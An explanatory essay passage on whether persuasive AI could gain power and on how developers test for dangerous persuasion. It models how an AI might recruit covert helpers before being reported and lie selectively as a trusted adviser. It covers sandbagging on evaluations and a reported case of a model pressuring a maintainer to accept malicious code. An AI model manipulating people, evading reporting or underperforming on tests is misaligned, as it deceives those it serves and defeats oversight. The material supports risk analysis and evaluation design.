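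An AI might not need a state to gain power. The essay predicts that the first targets would be the leaders of AI companies, whose models write software that runs almost everywhere and talk with hundreds of millions of people. It argues that these leaders would be easier to persuade than most people, because they tend to expect AI to turn out well and because people are biased towards things they helped to create. However, the essay offers no evidence that they are easy to persuade, and they have heard more warnings about deceptive AI than almost anyone.

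One commenter asked what an AI would do with its influence if it still needed people to run the economy. Another replied that it would convince everyone that AI was safe and speed up the deployment of robots that could replace people. Many companies and governments already want safe AI and more robots, so pushing them in that direction would take far less persuasion than turning people against their own goals.

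A third commenter imagined a likeable but not especially clever AI, with talented people who become attached to it and do difficult things for it. The commenter thought five slightly above-average people with different skills, who trusted each other through the AI, would be formidable. But the commenter had also noticed that young technical professionals, who would be the most useful helpers, seemed unusually resistant to such attachment.

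The threshold argument depends on how many people are both willing to help an AI gain power and in a position to do so. Suppose a chatbot has 900 million users, one in 10,000 of them has a job that would be useful to an AI seeking power, and one in 1,000 would help it. If willingness to help is unrelated to having a useful job, 90 people are both useful and willing. If people in useful jobs are a tenth as likely to help as other users, there are nine. The AI would still have to find them among the 90,000 people with useful jobs.

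Experiments on opinions are weak evidence of how hard it would be to recruit helpers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. The choice of persuasion strategy also seemed to matter less for actions than for attitudes. An AI that argues better than human debaters may therefore be no better than a simpler one at getting sympathetic people to act.

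### Trust instead of rhetoric

An AI might also gain influence by being right. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a persuasive AI should be pictured as an adviser whose advice is so good that trusting it is in the listener's interest, rather than as a salesman. In the essay's example, a busy politician's AI falsely reports that a longtime human adviser is disloyal. The AI's many earlier surprising claims turned out to be true, so the politician has no particular reason to doubt this one.

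Suppose an AI adviser makes 200 surprising claims in a year and only one is a deliberate lie. A politician who believes them all will be right 99.5% of the time. One who checks 20 at random has a 10% chance of checking the lie. Checking all 200 would catch it, but would waste most of the adviser's value. According to the essay, trust in such an adviser would lead people to believe things slightly outside what they would normally accept, but not that 1 + 1 = 3.

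Experiments partly support the argument. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first four conversations, the AI adviser always argued for the right answer in some groups and for the wrong answer in others. The fifth conversation showed how much this track record mattered.

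When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful AI 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the unhelpful AI 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, and Jones and colleagues found no advantage for a good track record. Participants relied heavily on the AI from the start and became warier only when they saw it make mistakes. In an experiment that compared AI with human advisers, people followed the AI 83% of the time and the humans 65%, and a good track record helped the AI more than it helped the humans.

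People had little reason to trust their own judgment on these puzzles. Students in a preliminary test got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing between the two answers. But a politician may be just as unsure about a technical question, and may not learn for years whether the advice was good.

Small sums of money do not remove this deference. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people about tiny visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong, and let participants decline to answer. In the first of five experiments, 36% of responses were "I don't know" when people had no AI, and 6% when they could ask one.

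In a later experiment, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. When participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, they asked the AI a little less often and got 17% right, compared with 33% for people without AI who had the same incentives. Someone deciding whether to dismiss a colleague has far more at stake than ten cents and would probably check more carefully.

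People who know a subject seem harder to mislead. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied quiz teams that could consult two AI advisers. When a team had the right answer, wrong advice misled it only 1.7% of the time.

### Why human advisers rarely take over

Governments have always relied on experts who know more than they do. Many are biased, for example by exaggerating the threats in their own field, and politicians often trust them too much or too little. Yet technical advisers seldom control the decision, and their biases have not destroyed democracies. A skeptic can expect much the same from AI advisers.

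Believers reply that a human expert advises a politician on one subject, and the politician still weighs the advice, asks other people and thinks about the expert's motives. An AI could advise on every subject, summarise the documents the politician reads and help the staff who would otherwise challenge it. The comparison with human experts therefore holds as long as decision-makers have other sources and can follow the arguments, but it would fail if events became so fast or complicated that they had to defer to the AI.

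Some skeptics say this is excessive deference, and that calling it persuasion is misleading. The AI in the politician's office does fit the usual definition of persuasion, because it changes beliefs through communication. But it needs to be an excellent adviser on many subjects rather than superhumanly skilled with words, so the danger depends more on its general capability than on how well it does in debating contests.

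### The risk of being reported

If an AI has, for illustration, a 1% chance of persuading each person it approaches, and the attempts are independent, the chance that 500 attempts all fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. The AI would therefore have about a 99% chance of persuading at least one person to help, but it would also risk being reported.

Now suppose that each attempt also has a 5% chance of exposing the AI and ending the effort. In the remaining 94% of cases, nothing happens and the AI tries someone else, so the result depends on whether success or exposure comes first. Exposure is five times as likely as success, so the AI's chance of succeeding is 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%, even if it can approach an unlimited number of people. If the risk of exposure is only 0.1% per attempt, its chance is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%.

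| Chance of persuading each person | 5% risk of exposure per attempt | 1% risk | 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 91% |
| 2% | 29% | 67% | 95% |
| 5% | 50% | 83% | 98% |

The AI's chance of recruiting a helper before being exposed depends only on the ratio between the chance that each person is persuaded and the chance that each person exposes it. Doubling the chance of persuasion helps the AI exactly as much as halving the chance of exposure, so reporting and detection matter as much as persuasive skill. They matter even more if the AI needs several helpers. With a 1% chance of persuading each person, the probability of recruiting three before the first exposure is about 75% if each person has a 0.1% chance of exposing the AI, but only about 0.5% if that chance is 5%.

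Nobody knows the real numbers, and they would vary with the request. In the covert test on Reddit, no user complained that the accounts might be AI, but a request to break a rule at work is much more likely to alarm people than an argument about politics. Earlier attempts would also affect later ones. One report could make a whole office suspicious, while an AI that learned from its failures could become more persuasive.

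People who refuse an AI's request but tell nobody also leave it free to continue, and a report helps only if someone has the authority to stop the AI. The British AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's model Mythos 5 pressured a software maintainer to accept malicious code during a cybersecurity test, although no real-world harm resulted. Le Monde Informatique's *Anthropic révèle que Mythos 5 a tenté de soumettre du code malveillant* (2026) reports that the model tried again after a first refusal.

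### Several signatures

Important decisions usually need more than one person's agreement. If an action requires two people, and the AI has an independent 1% chance of persuading each, it would persuade both in one pair out of 10,000. If it tried 500 pairs, its chance of at least one success would be only about 5%. Each additional person it approaches might also report it.

Believers can reply that the two people may not decide independently. If both rely on the same AI for advice, or the second tends to trust the first, persuading one makes it easier to persuade the other. Suppose the second person agrees half the time once the first has agreed. The chance of persuading both people in a pair rises to 0.5%, and the chance of succeeding with at least one of 500 pairs to about 92%. A second signature therefore protects an institution much better if the second person gets information from a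 different source.

### Rivals with their own AI

The AI's opponents may have AI too, and if both sides have equally good persuaders, much of the advantage could cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots campaigners compete with richer rivals. They also expect stricter security checks on digital platforms, which could keep a persuasive AI from reaching its targets.

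Even if every campaign had equal access to AI, its suppliers could still gain power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build and control the models could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A model with aims of its own might have similar leverage if both sides used it.

A rival AI could also expose lies, but only if it could notice them and had a reason to speak up. The listener would then have to decide which AI to believe. When one of the quiz teams had a wrong answer and one of its two AI advisers agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the other's correct advice 64.5% of the time. A second opinion may therefore do little for people whose first adviser already agrees with them.

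Societies also push back against anyone who gains power unusually fast, although *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* notes that revolutions are common and that some dictators kept power for life. How well this resistance protects a society depends on how quickly people detect the attempt to gain power.

### Harm without an AI that seeks power

AI persuasion could do serious damage even if no AI tried to gain power. Political movements, religions, companies and governments already use data to craft messages and choose what people see. With AI persuasion tools, they could win more converts and keep more members. This would probably lead to fewer, larger and more uniform ideologies, because the biggest groups would have the most money and data to improve their tools. People in a society divided this way would find it harder to notice its problems and agree on solutions, including to the dangers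 of AI.

Small advantages in persuasion multiply, so this argument does not require dramatic persuasive power. Suppose each believer in an idea normally passes it on to one new person before losing interest, so the number of believers stays constant. If better tools raise that average to 1.1 people, the idea will have almost seven times as many believers after 20 rounds (1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7). In reality, rival ideas would benefit from better tools too, and growth would slow as the idea ran out of receptive people. People who take the argument seriously often expect a gradual decline in public reasoning rather than a sudden collapse.

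*Polarization by Design* (2025) uses a mathematical model to describe another way this could happen. In the model, an elite can pay to change public opinion but does not know which policy it will want in future. If 80% of people support a policy, the elite would have to change the minds of more than 30% of the population to turn the majority against it. If 51% support it, changing 2% is enough. A divided public is therefore cheaper to sway, and in the model, society becomes polarized faster as AI makes persuasion cheaper. This is a theoretical result about what an elite would gain, not evidence that any elite is doing it.

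Optimists expect better persuasion tools to favor the truth, since the side with the facts will also have AI to explain them. Hackenburg and colleagues think AI persuasion could leave citizens better informed, or could overwhelm them with claims they cannot sort through. They argue that AI persuasion should be compared with the persuasion it would replace, and much existing political advocacy is already selective or misleading. But if public reasoning did get worse, accurate warnings about a manipulative AI would have less effect, and an AI that wanted power would need less persuasive skill to get it.

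## How is dangerous persuasion tested, and what can the tests miss?

Nobody knows how much persuasive power an AI would need to do serious harm, but AI companies have to decide before each release whether a new model has too much. Some measure persuasive power in experiments with paid participants. These experiments can miss a model's abilities, and they can also make a harmless result look alarming.

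### Where companies draw the line

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is safe to release. The first version graded models from low to critical on four risks: persuasion, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and models that act on their own. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would no longer assess models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people. OpenAI said it would rely on its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

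OpenAI's stated reason was that persuasion does not meet its criteria. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria for the risks it tracks closely. There must be a plausible path to harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability behind it. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021. Finally, its effects must be immediate or irreversible.

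OpenAI does not explain which of the five criteria persuasion fails. The last seems the most likely, since propaganda usually works slowly and a society can respond to it. But that reasoning fits elections better than it fits the engineer who gives an AI a password, where the damage could be immediate and permanent. OpenAI partly addresses that case by studying, but not yet tracking, a model's ability to carry out a long plan by itself, including "successful social engineering attacks when needed". Social engineering means tricking people into giving access.

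Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction on 22 September 2025, when it introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, the point at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", and if this could reasonably result in severe harm that would not be expected without generative AI. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps this definition but still calls it exploratory. The company agrees that such harm would be relatively slow and that societies could defend themselves. It sees this as a reason not to spend heavily on protecting a manipulative model from theft, but not as a reason to stop testing.

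Other developers have tested for persuasion. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. In a test that Anthropic published in 2024, its Claude 3 models were about as persuasive as humans, according to Linch.

### One test, step by step

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tested a model it released in November 2025:

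1. The company recruited 610 people in Britain through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They gave a number for how strongly they favoured or opposed a stance on some topic.
2. In one group, 421 people talked with an AI that had instructions to win them over to a particular position. The instructions also described manipulative techniques that the AI could use if it chose.
3. The other 189 people, the comparison group, read flashcards with common arguments about the topic.
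4. Everyone gave their opinion again. They could then donate to a related cause or sign a petition.
5. The researchers compared the two groups with an odds ratio.

Suppose 30 of every 100 flashcard readers change sides, and 40 of every 100 people who talk with the AI do. The odds of changing are 30 to 70 in the first group and 40 to 60 in the second. Dividing the second group's odds by the first's gives an odds ratio of about 1.6. A ratio of 1 would mean the AI did no better than the flashcards.

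Gemini 3 Pro beat the flashcards on most measures but was not significantly better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind concluded that the results were not close to its "alert threshold", which is meant to give early warning that a model might reach the critical level before the next assessment.

Google DeepMind may base an alert threshold on test results, expert judgement and other information, and no single published number triggers action. If a model reaches an alert threshold, experts assess how close it is to the critical level and the company draws up a response, which may include new safeguards. If the experts decide that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the company may move the alert threshold instead. The company could still release a model that reached the critical level once it judged that safeguards had made the remaining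 risk acceptable. When judging this, it may consider whether rival models are just as capable and less well protected.

The lack of a significant difference between the two Gemini models is weak evidence that persuasiveness had stopped growing. If 421 people had talked with each model and the older one had changed the minds of 30% of them, the newer one would have needed to change the minds of about 39% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. In the November 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, only about seven points separated the most persuasive model from the least.

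Google DeepMind has since expanded this part of its assessments. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about 15 pages on harmful manipulation, compared with seven on cyberattacks.

### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

A model that often tries to manipulate people is not necessarily good at it. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but there was no sign that this made it more effective.

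Akbulut and colleagues studied the difference in their larger experiments with Gemini 3 Pro. They looked for eight manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one technique when it was instructed to manipulate people, compared with 8.8% when it had a hidden goal but no such instructions. Yet the two versions were about equally successful at changing opinions. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to be less successful, although the model may have used those appeals when it was already failing.

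Tests of what a model is willing to do don't measure how persuasive it is. *Attempt to Persuade*, for example, tests willingness, but it could easily be mistaken for a measure of success.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, uses this benchmark to count how often models try to persuade. In August 2025, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models tried on nearly all controversial or conspiratorial topics, and less often on clearly harmful ones. A model that always refused would get a perfect score, however persuasive it might become if someone removed its safety training.

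### Why a low score may hide a strong persuader

Safety training can also distort tests of whether persuasion succeeds. In the health experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, people chose between two invented food supplements. Without manipulative instructions, Gemini 3 Pro was less likely to strengthen people's preferences than the flashcards shown to a comparison group. The researchers suspect that safety training made the model stick closely to its health information, and participants did find it more repetitive in these experiments. But the flashcards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from a focus group, and this made the AI look less persuasive by comparison.

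OpenAI avoids this problem for the risks it tracks by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses. Its framework no longer tracks persuasion and does not require such a test for it.

Poor instructions can also hide a model's ability. When Chen and colleagues told models to rely on information, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more persuasive, but GPT-5's persuasive effect fell by nearly half. A tester who tried only that instruction would have underestimated GPT-5. For this reason, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what a model can do.

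A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This is harder to detect in persuasion than in mathematics, where testers can notice that a model solves hard problems but fails easy ones. When a model fails to persuade someone, testers can't easily tell whether it held back or the person was hard to persuade.

Ethical rules also limit the tests. Researchers may deceive participants to some extent. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, invented non-profits, investment funds and supplements, and told people the truth afterwards. But they considered it indefensible to cause real harm, and when they didn't instruct the AI to manipulate people, they told it not to deceive anyone. A fraudster would accept neither limit. AI did better in the covert test on Reddit than in OpenAI's own test.

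The tests are also narrow. Each participant had one text conversation with Gemini, with at least five messages from each side. The researchers did not test voice, companionship or romance, or attempts to exploit especially vulnerable people.

Published research also lags behind the release of new models. Akbulut and colleagues released their full study of Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, a month after Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) introduced its successor. Companies can test unreleased models, but outsiders then have to trust results they cannot easily check.

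### Why a high score may exaggerate the danger

Participants in these studies are paid to keep talking. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) helped run the experiments with 19 models and nearly 77,000 people. In *How do AI models persuade?*, AISI cautions that the most effective persuasion happened in long, information-filled exchanges, and that it is unclear whether people would choose to have such conversations outside a study. AISI also sees little evidence so far of large-scale malicious persuasion using AI, but it wants researchers to keep monitoring new models.

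The stakes are also low. In the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, Americans could give up part of a $3 bonus. In the finance experiments, where the AI was most effective, people divided an imaginary $1,000 between two invented funds and could then risk a real bonus of $1. They had no prior opinion of the funds, and their savings didn't depend on the choice. Talking someone out of a pension plan they have held for 20 years would probably be much harder.

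A high score may not reflect manipulation. The researchers counted everyone whose beliefs or behaviour changed, including people persuaded by a good argument, and could not tell how many had been manipulated.

Replacing people with simulated targets makes testing cheaper but adds another source of error. Akbulut and colleagues also had Gemini talk with chatbots that played the participants. Gemini used manipulative techniques more often with the chatbots than with real people, whether or not its instructions mentioned such techniques. The researchers think this is probably because the chatbots behaved differently from people in conversation. A test with only simulated targets could therefore make a model look more manipulative than it is with people. The comparison covered only how often Gemini tried to manipulate, not whether it succeeded. To compare success, researchers would have to test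 the same AI on real and simulated targets and measure how much it influenced each group.

### Tests that could separate the two sides

Several experiments could avoid these weaknesses without putting anyone at serious risk. In the simplest, researchers give each participant £50 and warn them that someone will spend an hour trying to talk them into giving it up. Participants who resist keep the money. A third of the participants face an AI, a third face a skilled human, and a third face nobody. The last group is included because some people might give up the money out of curiosity. The persuader may not offer payment or make threats.

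If humans succeeded with 5% of targets and the AI with 10%, about 430 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably. The prizes would cost at most about £65,000. If none of the 430 people in the AI group gave in, the AI's true success rate would probably be below 0.7%. People who believe an AI could manipulate almost anyone should expect a much higher rate, even among targets who know it will try.

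A second experiment could measure how often people report an AI that asks them to break rules. If an AI needs secret helpers, this matters as much as its persuasiveness. Many companies already send their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. With the staff's general consent, a company could also have its AI assistant occasionally ask for something against the rules, such as the password to a dummy account. Some employees would comply, some would refuse without reporting the request, and some would report it. If four complied for every 20 who reported the request, an AI that approached one person after another would have about a 17% chance of finding a helper before anyone reported it.

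To test whether an AI's influence builds up over repeated conversations, researchers could ask people to talk with one every week for six months. Participants would agree to let it try to influence them on one of 50 listed issues, without knowing which. The AI would argue for a policy with half of them and against it with the other half, so the study wouldn't push the whole group in one direction. A comparison group would have only one persuasive conversation. The final survey would come a month after the last conversation.

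If each conversation moved people 10 points, 40% of that shift remained after a month, and the effects added up, the weekly group would still be about 21 points from its starting view at the final survey. People who had only one conversation would be about four points from theirs. Skeptics would expect a much smaller gap between the two groups.

Persuading people to make difficult choices is easier to study ethically when the choice is good for them. For example, an AI and experienced counsellors could each try to help smokers quit, and researchers could check the results with a breath test a year later. Success would show that AI can change difficult behaviour, but it would be weaker evidence that AI can persuade people to act against their own wishes, because many smokers already want to quit.

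Finally, AI could compete with experienced salespeople and negotiators at their own work. A company could randomly assign callers to an AI or to its best salespeople, both speaking aloud, and count only sales that customers had not cancelled after two months. If the salespeople sold to 5% of callers and the AI to 6%, the company would need about 8,100 callers in each group to detect the difference reliably. The AI and the negotiators could bargain with the same opponents over real money. If the AI won both contests, that would count against the view that AI is persuasive only in text chats with paid volunteers, while clear losses would support it.
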